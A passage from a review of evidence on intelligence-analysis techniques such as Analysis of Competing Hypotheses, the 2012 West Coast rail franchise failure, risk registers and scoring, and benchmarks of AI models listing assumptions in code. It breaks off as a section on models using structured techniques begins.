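Analysts can reduce the first fault by weighting the evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reproduces the scoring of a widely used ACH program from the Palo Alto Research Center. The analyst rates each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low. Depending on these ratings, an item that is "very inconsistent" with a hypothesis counts between 1 and 4 points against it, and an "inconsistent" item counts between half a point and 2 points.

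This fixes the port example. The ballot papers are credible, relevant and very inconsistent with a long closure, so they count 4 points against it. The speech and the picket rota are credible but not very relevant, so they count 1 point each against reopening. Reopening now ranks first because it has only 2 points against it, compared with 4 for a long closure.

But the repair fails when there are five weak items instead of two. The score is then 5 points against reopening and 4 against closure, so the table again favours closure, although Bayes' theorem still gives reopening an 87% chance. Adding up points can be sound, because adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios gives exactly the Bayesian answer. But on that scale the ballot papers should count about 13 times as much as one angry speech, and the program allows a ratio of at most 4 to 1 between two fully credible items.

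ACH also asks analysts to assess diagnosticity and remove items that don't distinguish between the hypotheses. Removing the weak items would give the right answer here, but is risky when there are many. Fourteen independent items as weak as the speech would together outweigh the ballot papers and lower the chance of reopening to 47%.

Analysts can also disagree about the grades. Suppose five items count mildly against outcome A, at 1 point each, for a total of 5, and three items count a little more strongly against outcome B. An analyst who marks those three "very inconsistent", at 2 points each, has 6 points against B and prefers A. A colleague who marks them "inconsistent", at 1 point each, has 3 points against B and prefers B. The two may read the evidence the same way and differ only on how strongly an item must count against an outcome to be marked "very inconsistent".

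Karvetski and Mandel tested the weighted version on 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, with a verdict such as "likely", and claims from two informants, each with a reliability code. Before the cases, participants wrote down the probability they attached to each word and code, so the researchers could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that followed from each person's own numbers.

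People's answers were on average 31 percentage points away from what their own numbers implied, and ACH made no significant difference. The researchers also included mirror-image cases, in which the same evidence pointed the other way. Answers to these should have been mirror images too, but they were off by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 points without it. This 4-point difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

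The weights didn't cancel out worthless evidence either. When ACH users thought a claim was as likely to be false as true, they still marked it as favouring whatever it asserted, and it moved their scores about 32% as much as a claim they considered certain. The people without ACH didn't mark evidence this way, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they made the same mistake.

Karvetski and Mandel also summarise an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. Users did this more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. A table with one row per item makes this error easy, because a repeated fact takes up two rows and is counted twice.

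### Effects on bias

The main purpose of ACH is to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes or to give it too much weight. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether it does so with 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants considered three explanations for the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity had ignited them, or the gun captain had planted a device.

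Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. Twelve used ACH and graded each item as they read it, while the other twelve graded the evidence only at the end. The researchers measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it.

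| Participants | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 12 with analysis experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| 12 without analysis experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. It looks large, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The test also treated the nine pairs of ratings from each person as if they came from nine different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The finding is a reason to run a larger trial with novices, but not a good reason to train a whole agency.

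ACH did make people's misreadings more balanced. When ACH users mistook a neutral item for evidence about an explanation, they counted it in favour 53 times out of 101, compared with 61 out of 78 for the others. But there was no sign that ACH reduced anchoring. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that one explanation, static electricity, looked weak at first and strongest at the end. Confidence in it rose from 22.9 to 31.6 points with ACH and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 without it, but individuals varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

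A British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to UK intelligence services. Its case came from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the extra weight people give to evidence they see first or last. The experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this result is weak evidence against ACH.

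In a larger trial, 191 law students chose which further evidence to collect about a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table.

Working analysts may also be less biased than the designers of ACH assumed. Researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets puzzles whose answers showed how they had used the evidence. Forty-one weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 12 relied only on supporting evidence, and nine relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed the credibility of the sources, nearly all of the 41 who weighed both kinds of evidence changed their answers to match, but only three of the nine who relied on contradicting evidence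 did. Most participants would have used less of the evidence if they had followed ACH strictly.

### Effects on accuracy

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative trial of accuracy, which involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half had half a day of ACH training from their organisation's own trainers and then had to use ACH. The others could work as they liked and had the training afterwards.

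The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language or using social media, were in each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the next most likely one.

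| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of all 12 traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

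(Some analysts in the second group didn't write down enough to score, so two of the totals are below 25.)

The ACH group was more thorough in some ways, but it was no better at finding the answer. Neither group did well, given that guessing would be right a quarter of the time. ACH has no step for considering base rates, so the low use of population shares is unsurprising. More surprisingly, nine people in the ACH group filled in a table and then reached a conclusion that didn't match it. A reviewer who read those tables would have misunderstood how the analysts had decided.

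After the exercise, the same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The man belonged to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The average error for each tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial provides no evidence that ACH helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

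ACH users did learn from the table which traits were useful. Participants also rated each trait's usefulness, and the ACH users' ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. Yet ACH users who rated the traits better were no more accurate about the tribes, while in the other group, better raters also tended to give better probabilities. A possible reason is that ACH users judged the traits one by one and then combined them with a poor scoring rule. If so, a team could keep the table for finding the important evidence and work out the probability another way.

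Simple arithmetic helped much more than ACH. The average error across all 50 analysts was 23 points. When the researchers moved each person's four figures to the nearest set that added up to 100%, the error fell to 15, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. Dividing each figure by the total instead reduced the error to 13. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging just three people's figures gave most of that improvement.

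Part of the gain from averaging is less impressive than it looks, because averaging random numbers also reduced the error by pulling extreme figures towards the middle. But averaging the real answers put the tribes in a better order, which averaging random numbers did not do. A team can easily rescale the figures in a log, but it should do so only for outcomes that exclude each other, unlike the port team's assumptions A1 to A3, which can all be true.

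In the earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel summarise, participants gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their individual accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a control group, but the average of their answers was more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew as more people were included in the average. This is what we would expect if ACH led people to make the same mistakes, but the summary doesn't include the correlation between their errors, so this explanation remains a guess.

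### The layout of the table

A later experiment tested whether it matters that ACH puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows. The participants were 161 staff and students at a British university, with an average age of 20. Some saw the usual ACH layout, some saw the same table with the hypotheses in rows, and some read the evidence as text.

In the main task, one hypothesis had more evidence in its favour, but the other had more support overall once the reader also counted the evidence against each. Most people who saw the ACH layout or the text chose the first hypothesis, while most who saw the hypotheses in rows chose the second. This may be because rows let people read everything about one hypothesis before moving on to the next, while an ACH table makes the reader switch between hypotheses at every item. The layout had no effect on whether people responded to a change in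 the sources' credibility, which 75% to 78% of each group did.

This is one result from one short task, and it needs repeating with analysts and longer tables. It suggests that teams should test the layout of a log rather than copy it from a handbook. The port log may already have the better layout, since each row contains both the basis for an assumption and the events that would undermine it.

### Sharing a table with a group

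*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reports the CACHE study, the closest of these experiments to a test of a shared log. CACHE was a web program for using ACH in a group. Each user had their own table but could open their colleagues' tables. A running list showed what evidence the colleagues had added and where their grades differed.

The 27 participants, mostly students, worked on the USS Iowa case with 80 items of evidence. The researchers gave each person a role, such as Navy expert, and presented the early evidence in a way that favoured one explanation. Nine people then worked alone, nine in groups of three who all favoured the same explanation, and nine in groups of three who each favoured a different one. By the end, the evidence supported all three explanations equally, so an unbiased person would have given each about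 33%.

| Working arrangement | Belief in the favoured explanation after the first round | Belief at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62% | 41% |
| In a mixed group | 56% | 47% |
| In a like-minded group | 57% | 72% |

People in like-minded groups became more biased even though they had the same software, the same training and, by the end, access to the same evidence as everyone else. People in mixed groups became less biased, but did no better than people working alone. Everyone used ACH, so the study can't show whether ACH itself reduced bias. The study was also very small, with only three groups of each kind, and its significance tests treated people in the same group as independent although they had influenced each other.

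The study also recorded which items people opened and which they added to their tables, although some of these records are missing. On average, members of like-minded groups opened 35 items and added 39, while members of mixed groups opened 46 and added 53. Both added more items than they had opened because the program showed a one-sentence summary of each item, and people often relied on that. An assistant that fills a log with neat summaries also makes it tempting to rely on them without opening the sources.

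Sharing didn't help groups cover more evidence either. The members of a mixed group together used about 64 of the 80 items, and members of a like-minded group used 52. When the researchers combined the tables of three people who had worked alone, the tables covered 65 to 67 items.

A team with an AI assistant may resemble a like-minded group if the assistant forms its view after reading the analyst's log, or a mixed group if it works from separate evidence. The difference matters because the CACHE study shows that the same sharing tool can accompany either more or less bias. All the study's participants were people, however, so it can't settle which kind of group a team with an assistant resembles.

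### What people miss when a list is incomplete

The participants in the ACH trials had a complete list of hypotheses, which real analysts often lack. Older research examines what happens when a list leaves something out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The failure was a car that wouldn't start, and the full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems".

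People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to its last branch, "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen to about 47%, but the group put it at 14%. Professional mechanics also failed to allow for much of what was missing.

One objection is that people may have noticed the missing causes but counted them under the remaining branches, for example by treating a faulty starter as battery trouble. This probably explains some of the effect, but it would matter less in a log, where entries are often too specific to cover a missing cause. An entry about a vote by the dockers' union wouldn't cover a walkout by the crane drivers. The experiment still suggests that an "anything else" row at the bottom of a log won't make up for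 a missing entry.

Splitting a cause into parts has the opposite effect. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. The British analysts' probabilities also added up to more when the options were split. When they judged only whether the captured man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to 95% on average with ACH and 98% without. When they judged the four tribes one by one, the totals rose to 177% with ACH and 154% without. An assistant that turns one worry into four log entries could therefore make it seem more likely without adding any evidence.

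### Testing the search for assumptions

None of these trials tests the Key Assumptions Check on its own, so they provide no evidence that it makes conclusions more accurate. The findings about ACH don't carry over directly, because the check has no scoring rule and so avoids the problem with counting inconsistencies.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest, but some didn't make their key assumptions clear. This comparison can't show that the techniques caused the broader coverage, because analysts with more time or more interest in method may be more likely to use them. RAND noted that controlled experiments could test what the techniques contribute.

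Dhami and colleagues summarise the closest evidence on logs, an experiment with 20 students. Some used ordinary ACH software, and others used a version that also asked for the premises behind their conclusions and for critical questions about each argument. The second group stated their assumptions more explicitly, searched more completely and reasoned in a way that was easier to repeat. Dhami and colleagues doubt that this would reduce bias or make judgments more accurate. The result does support the modest claim that people write down more of their assumptions when a form asks for them.

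A proper trial would randomly assign analysts to use the Key Assumptions Check or to spend the same time reviewing their draft however they liked. Without the second group, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of extra review time.

### Replies from the techniques' defenders

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that predates the trial with 50 analysts, gives a more favourable assessment. It drew on a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and reports moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view. It also concludes that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which supports part of ACH but not its central rule. An accompanying experiment with 21 students had a similar result. Two later reviewers examined six experiments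 on ACH and found little or no overall benefit, though one of them had helped to run several of those experiments.

In the trial with 50 analysts, only five of the 25 in the ACH group followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. Defenders of ACH can argue that the participants didn't really use it, and half a day of training may be too little. But the training was the organisation's own, so the trial shows what the technique does in ordinary use. More training might not help either, because the rule most of the group broke is the one that conflicts most clearly with Bayes' theorem.

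Another reply is that the tasks were unrealistic. Real analysts don't get exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses or a prisoner on truth serum, as in the tribe exercise. Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH should do better on a neat problem than on a messy one. That is only partly convincing, because a table may be most useful when there is too much evidence to remember, and 12 traits fit on one page. The USS Iowa experiment had 60 items, which is closer to real work, but its 24 participants were too few to settle the matter. Karvetski and Mandel used vague words and doubtful informants to make their cases more realistic and still found no benefit, though each case had only three items of evidence.

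The strongest reply is that structured techniques can have benefits other than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they force analysts to set out their reasoning, challenge their assumptions and examine other explanations. The British trial partly supports this, since the ACH group considered more of the evidence and was far more likely to test its own conclusion. A written record can also help a colleague take over the work or an inquiry find out what went wrong.

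But a record is useful for these purposes only if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion, and the records of nine of the 25 ACH users didn't. None of these trials measured whether a reviewer finds more errors with a table than without one. That would be a fairer test of a log than whether it improves its author's first answer, because organisations keep logs largely so that other people can check the work.

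## How organisations have used logs and risk registers

Analysts at work can usually choose whether to use a structured technique, whereas those in a trial use one because the researchers ask them to. Most finished papers show no sign of one. RAND looked for structured techniques in three samples of US intelligence papers, including one from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies.

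| Sample | Papers | Papers that used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments posted in two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four topics | 20 | 8 |

That makes 18 papers out of 63, or 29%. The share across all intelligence papers is probably lower, because RAND chose long CIA papers, where it expected techniques to be most common, and left out the Council's shortest memos. Some authors may have used a technique without mentioning it, but RAND thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, since nearly all had a note explaining their research methods.

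Ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios. RAND describes only one that rested on a Key Assumptions Check, and its appendix was close to a log. The appendix listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, it assessed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps in the information and examined whether the assumption had once been true but no longer was. It also recorded the level of confidence in each assumption, any dissenting views and how much the conclusion depended on the assumption.

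The papers that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and were generally better at separating assumptions from judgments. Papers without them tended to predict that current trends would continue, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind that view. RAND noticed that some of the papers with structured techniques also had unclear assumptions, and these could be central ones. For example, one paper named two factors that would decide the outcome but didn't explain why it had picked those two.

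Listing assumptions also did not guarantee that anyone had tested them. Many of the Council's papers opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. One memo relied on a crucial assumption that RAND thought was open to challenge.

These comparisons are weak evidence that the techniques improve analysis. The reviewers knew which papers used a technique when they judged quality, and a paper built on scenarios will almost by definition score well for considering alternatives. RAND didn't check whether any of the papers turned out to be right.

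### Why analysts skip the techniques

RAND also interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, and held a focus group with analysts. Almost everyone reported that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for papers with short deadlines. Advocates replied that using a technique early saves time later, when colleagues edit the paper and agree its wording. Neither side had figures to support its view, because no agency routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made.

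RAND also doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to follow the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes, and suggested publishing some of this work only for other analysts. It warned that a scenario paper has limited value if nobody returns to it. RAND mentioned one paper in the CIA sample that revisited the previous year's scenarios.

### The West Coast rail competition

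In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport held a competition for a contract to run trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than 13 years. On 15 August it announced that it would give the contract to First, a transport group, instead of Virgin, which already ran the trains. On 3 October it cancelled the competition because officials had made serious mistakes. Sam Laidlaw, a business executive on the department's board, led the inquiry and set out his findings in the department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012).

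The mistakes concerned a loan. A company that runs a rail franchise has little money of its own and may collapse in a recession, so the department could require its parent company to promise it a loan. The department told bidders that it would set the size of this loan using a model with 500 possible paths for the economy. Officials would increase the loan until the operator failed in no more than 22 of the paths, or 4.4%.

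The project team knew early on that this model had a different purpose, which was to set the terms on which the department and the operator would share the risk of weak economic growth. The team was unlikely to have time to build another. Officials then made two errors in using the model.

The first was about inflation. The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as cash amounts that already allowed for inflation, and so understated the loans by nearly 50%. If inflation were 3% a year, for example, a loan of £100 million in 2010 prices would be about £151 million in cash 14 years later. The two kinds of price are easy to confuse, and one of the inquiry's formal findings describes the mistake the wrong way round.

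The second error was about elasticity, or how strongly rail revenue responds to the economy. With an elasticity of 1.4, revenue falls by about 1.4% when national output falls by 1%. The model used 1.4, but the department had told bidders it would use 1.8 when adjusting their revenue forecasts. If the model had also used 1.8, some loans would have been two to three times as large as those the department requested. Tests by the accountants Ernst & Young suggested that, at an elasticity of 1.8, the requested loans left a risk of failure of about 30% instead of 4.4%.

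Officials then departed from the published method. Fourteen of them met on 27 June to decide the size of the loans. They asked First for £140 million on top of the £60 million of loan and equity in its bid, and Virgin for £40 million. The model's figure for Virgin's loan was zero under the adjustments that the department's technical advisers had proposed. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the guidance that committed the department to using the model's figures.

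The minister later received a briefing paper stating that the loan kept the risk of default at 4.4%. The decision rested on different reasoning from what was written down, as in the ACH trial where nine analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their tables. In UK Parliament's *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published*, a committee of MPs calls on the department to explain why ministers and senior officials received misleading accounts of the calculation.

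Laidlaw blamed several problems, including a rushed timetable, unclear responsibilities, a loss of experienced staff and poor checking of the model. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) reached similar conclusions, but it drew on the same evidence as the inquiry, so it adds little independent support.

### Would a log have caught the errors?

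A log would have been more likely to expose the elasticity error than the others. A row for elasticity, listing every document that used it, would have put 1.4 and 1.8 side by side. But noticing the error might not have led the department to correct it. An internal paper, probably from January 2012, had already warned that a higher elasticity would raise the risk of default, and that the loans needed to prevent this would probably be too large for bidders to provide, but the department went ahead with 1.4.

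The inflation error would have been harder to catch with a log, because people who misread a number don't know they are making an assumption. A log would have helped only if its layout required a unit for every figure, or if the people who built the model had written the entry and the people who used it had read it. The Department for Transport's inquiry found that the model's builders seemed to think checking whether its results made sense was not their job. A log entry with a named owner might have made someone responsible for that check.

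The competition also included an assumptions record, which First supplied with its bid in early May. The record briefly described an assumption about high revenue growth in the first year, but not how much that assumption mattered. The department's technical advisers discovered its importance on 22 June, about two days after officials had told both bidders how large a loan to expect. The "sensitivity" field in the British government's template is meant to prevent such late discoveries, but it can do so only if the person filling it in has tested what happens when the assumption changes.

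A log would therefore probably have exposed the elasticity mismatch and might have exposed the inflation error. It probably wouldn't have changed the meeting on 27 June, because the officials there already had written guidance and didn't consult it.

### From the rail failure to the AQuA Book

In October 2012 the heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to examine how departments checked their models. HM Treasury published his conclusions in 2013 as the *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models*.

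Macpherson recommended that each important model have one named senior owner throughout its life. The owner would have to confirm that users understand the model's main assumptions, and approve the model again before anyone uses it for a new purpose. In the rail competition, this rule would have required someone to state that a model built for sharing risk was also suitable for setting loans. Macpherson also told departments to say openly when they had no time for proper checks. Many of the organisations consulted for the review named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, as the American analysts did.

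Another recommendation led to a working group of officials from across government, which wrote the AQuA Book. In his foreword to the first edition (March 2015), Macpherson links the book to the failed competition. The Government Analysis Function has since revised the book. According to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), a team of 15 wrote the new edition and added sections on uncertainty and on "black box" models.

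Guidance doesn't ensure that people keep logs. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) examined 12 case studies in four departments, nine years after Macpherson's review. The auditors expected every important model to have a single record of its data and assumptions, with the source and quality of each. Some models had no such record, and others had a backlog of assumptions to update.

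The Department for Work and Pensions used models to estimate how many staff it needed. The models relied on a list of administrative tasks and the time each one took, but gaps in the records meant the basis for these figures wasn't always clear. The pandemic then disrupted the department's plans to collect new evidence. Better records would have shown where the old figures came from, but the department would still have needed new evidence of how long the tasks now took.

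The auditors also found that the person checking a model often worked in the same team as the people who built it. In one department's accounts, the National Audit Office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models. Colleagues in the modelling teams had reviewed these calculations, but nobody independent had. This supports the concern that an assistant that has read the analyst's log is a weak independent check on it.

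The audit can't show whether logs prevent errors, because it didn't compare models with and without logs. Even that comparison could mislead, because departments may keep the best records for their riskiest models, which have more ways to go wrong, and because careful checkers find more errors.

### A risk register that missed the main risk

According to the Department for Transport's inquiry, the rail project team started a risk register in October 2010 and updated it every month. But the loans did not appear in it until 22 June 2012, when the team listed the risk that bidders might not accept the amount required. Before then, the team had not listed the risk that it lacked a suitable tool for setting the loans, or that it might get the calculation wrong.

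Some entries may have been formalities. The team recorded a staff shortage as a risk in February 2012 and closed the entry in June. Laidlaw found no evidence that the department had considered any material change to the team's resources between those dates.

Few of the entries reached senior officials. From May 2012 the board that oversaw rail franchising saw only one to three risks for each project. The risk registers sent to the department's main board between January 2011 and August 2012 contained no specific risk about this competition.

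Critics argue that risk registers create an illusion of control, because a manager who sees a table of risks, scores and owners may believe that someone is dealing with the danger. The rail project fits this criticism. Outside reviewers received one version of the register in July 2012 and didn't examine how officials had set the loans. They gave the competition a green rating and judged it "well placed" for the award of the contract. Senior officials relied heavily on such reviews, and the competition collapsed 11 weeks later.

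Still, this is one project, and Laidlaw investigated it because it failed. Successful projects may have equally poor registers, but nobody holds an inquiry into them. In 2010, Karel de Bakker and colleagues reviewed ten years of research on IT projects. They found that researchers had learned a lot about why such projects fail, but had little evidence that project managers used this knowledge to manage risks.

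An organisation could get clearer evidence on whether registers help by introducing them, or a better kind of register, in randomly chosen projects first. Simply comparing projects with and without registers could mislead. Registers may look useful because well-run projects keep better ones and also do everything else better, or they may look harmful because difficult projects need longer ones.

Risk managers often reply that when a register is neglected, the fault lies with management rather than the tool. Laidlaw's findings partly support them. Staff told his team that they felt inhibited from raising serious problems, partly because some senior officials seemed unwilling to listen, and he concluded that better procedures would not be enough without good leadership. But if a register works only where people already listen to warnings, it will do little for organisations that ignore them,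 which are the ones that most need it.

### The trouble with risk scores

Multiplying likelihood scores by impact scores can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the port's managers score a risk's likelihood as 2 if its chance is above 50% and its impact as 2 if it would cost more than £50 million. Each score is otherwise 1. The expected loss in the last column is the chance multiplied by the cost.

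| Risk | Chance | Cost | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to the cranes overrun. | 65% | £10 million | 2 × 1 = 2 | £6.5 million |
| Union members reject the deal. | 40% | £35 million | 1 × 1 = 1 | £14 million |
| A fire destroys a warehouse. | 10% | £65 million | 1 × 2 = 2 | £6.5 million |

The rejected deal has the lowest score, but its expected loss is more than twice as large as either of the others. Managers who followed the scores would leave it until last, though even picking a risk at random would give them a one in three chance of starting with it. The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that scores can be worse than random when the likelier risks are also the milder ones, which is common.

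A finer scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose each point on a five-point scale covers 20 percentage points of likelihood or £20 million of cost. A 41% chance of losing £41 million scores 3 × 3 = 9, while a 39% chance of losing £59 million scores 2 × 3 = 6. The second risk scores lower even though its expected loss is larger, at about £23 million compared with £17 million.

Managers can't decide what to do first from a ranking by expected loss alone, even if the ranking is correct. If it would cost £1 million to prevent the crane repairs from overrunning and £20 million to prevent a deal from being rejected, the money is better spent on the repairs.

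Risk scores are easier to defend for sorting a long list into rough groups than for deciding which risks to deal with. Defenders can argue that scores are only a way to start a discussion, and that exact percentages would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. That is a fair case for rough sorting, but a team deciding which risks to deal with can show its uncertainty by giving a range, such as a 30 to 50% chance, and still avoid the loss of information in the table.

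The same problem affects logs that grade assumptions as red, amber or green. In the port log, the analyst can instead record that lowering A2 from 80% to 55% cuts the forecast by nine percentage points. That is much more useful than an amber label for deciding whether A2 is worth checking.

### What an AI assistant might change

None of the papers or projects described above involved an AI assistant, so we can only infer how one would affect these problems. The clearest benefit would be less effort. If analysts skip the Key Assumptions Check because it takes too long, an assistant that drafts the first list could make them more willing to do it, though somebody would still have to judge the entries.

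An assistant could also help keep a log consistent and up to date. The *How we wrote the AQuA Book* post from the Government Actuary's Department says its team would now use AI to make tone and definitions consistent across chapters. A similar check of the rail documents could have found the two elasticities. It might also have raised a false alarm about a third figure, the 1.25 in the contract. *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report Appendices* explains that this figure relates to the 1.4 in the model, so the difference was not a mistake. A person who understood the model would have had to decide which mismatch mattered.

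An assistant can remind an entry's owner that a review is overdue, or notice that a news report contradicts the entry, but it can't always supply the new evidence. For the staffing models, someone would still have had to measure how long each task took.

The number of entries could become a bigger problem. The board that oversaw rail franchising saw at most three risks per project, and the problems with the model were not among the risks that reached senior officials. If an assistant had added 30 plausible risks to the register, the important ones could more easily have been left out of those three.

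Using an assistant could also weaken ownership of the log's entries. HM Treasury wants a named senior person to answer for each model, and an assistant can't take on that responsibility. A team could put an analyst's name beside everything the assistant writes, but an analyst who receives 30 new entries overnight may not take real responsibility for them. To guard against this, the team could keep the assistant's suggestions in a separate list until a person has read each one, decided that it matters and agreed to own it.

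## Tests of how well AI models write and read logs

Reviewers need to know how far to trust an assistant's suggested entries, which may omit the most important assumption or include one that did not affect the assistant's answer. When the assistant reads the log, it may give old or mistaken entries too much weight. Researchers have tested for each of these faults, though usually on separate tasks and often with models that now have successors.

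### Assumptions hidden in computer code

The closest test of completeness comes from programming, where a short request leaves many choices to the model. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, counts a choice as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

1. The request does not state it.
2. The program behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request, but would make the program behave differently for some input.

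Suppose a developer asks for a login system that checks passwords. A typical program scrambles each stored password with MD5, an old method that attackers can easily break. The developer didn't ask for MD5, and bcrypt, a safer method, would have met the request equally well. Users can still log in, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem.

Wu's system, AssumptionMiner, makes the model list such choices beside the code. Each record has a category, a description, the reason for the choice, the alternatives, the lines of code it affects and a severity of low, medium or high. It also has a score for the model's confidence that it has found a real assumption, which measures something different from the 80% beside A2 in the port log. The records have no owner or review date, but the list of alternatives would be a useful addition to the port log because the writer would have to say what else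 could happen.

The benchmark has 180 programming tasks and 676 assumptions. Its main score, F1, combines recall, the share of the reference assumptions that the model found, with precision, the share of the model's entries that match a reference assumption. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If a forecast rests on ten assumptions and a model lists eight, six of them correct, its recall is 60%, its precision is 75% and its F1 is 0.67. A model that listed only one assumption, a correct one, would have 100% precision but an F1 of only 0.18.

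Two open models working together, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, scored 0.82. For this score, an entry counts as correct if it falls in the same broad category as a reference assumption for that task, such as data format or error policy, which is a generous standard. For example, a program that searches a list for two numbers with a given sum may return only the first pair it finds, and an empty list if there is no pair. Wu classifies both choices as error policy, so an entry about a different error would still count as finding one of them.

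The score falls to 0.66 when the entry also has to name the same decision as the reference. This means that about 450 of the two models' 689 entries named a reference assumption. The models also missed about a third of the reference list. They were better at noticing what kind of choice the program had made than at identifying the choice. A similar entry in the port log would be "something about the union vote", which nobody could check.

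Even the stricter score is approximate. Software decided whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and it agreed with a person on 24 of 30 test pairs. GPT-4o wrote the reference list, so an assumption it overlooked doesn't count as missing. Two developers accepted almost all of the 111 entries they checked, but they weren't asked to look for missing ones. GPT-4o scored 0.81 under the stricter rule against its own list.

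Some of the mistakes would matter in any log. One model missed that a program kept its list of users only in temporary memory, because nothing in the code drew attention to it. One log entry wrongly stated that login tokens expired after an hour. Security assumptions were among the hardest to find. The three larger models scored 0.50 to 0.53 in that category, although the benchmark contains only five security assumptions.

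The instructions made a large difference. In early trials on 30 tasks, the model scored 0.41 when asked only for a list of assumptions, and 0.59 when asked to go through the choices in the code, name an alternative to each and then fill in the form.

AssumptionMiner also uses its records to update the program. When a developer changes an assumption, the system rewrites only the lines linked to it. It made smaller edits than other methods, but only 83% of its edited programs were valid code, compared with 100% for the others. In most of the failures, changing one assumption broke the code behind another. This is one more reason for a log to record how its entries depend on each other.

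All four models that Wu tested date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

### Models with structured techniques

A team might try to improve its log entries by giving the assistant the techniques that intelligence analysts learn. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before the Action* with HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases drawn from scientific papers, company accounts, computer failures and accident reports. They removed the experts' conclusions from each case and left the facts. Models then proposed hypotheses worth investigating, and another model compared the answers in pairs.

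Fifteen models worked through the cases twice, first answering directly and then with a choice of 12 skills adapted from a handbook of structured analytic techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming. The table shows five of the models. The win rate is how often a model's answer beat its rivals'. The last two columns show how the skills changed the model's rating, on a scale where the average is about 1,500.

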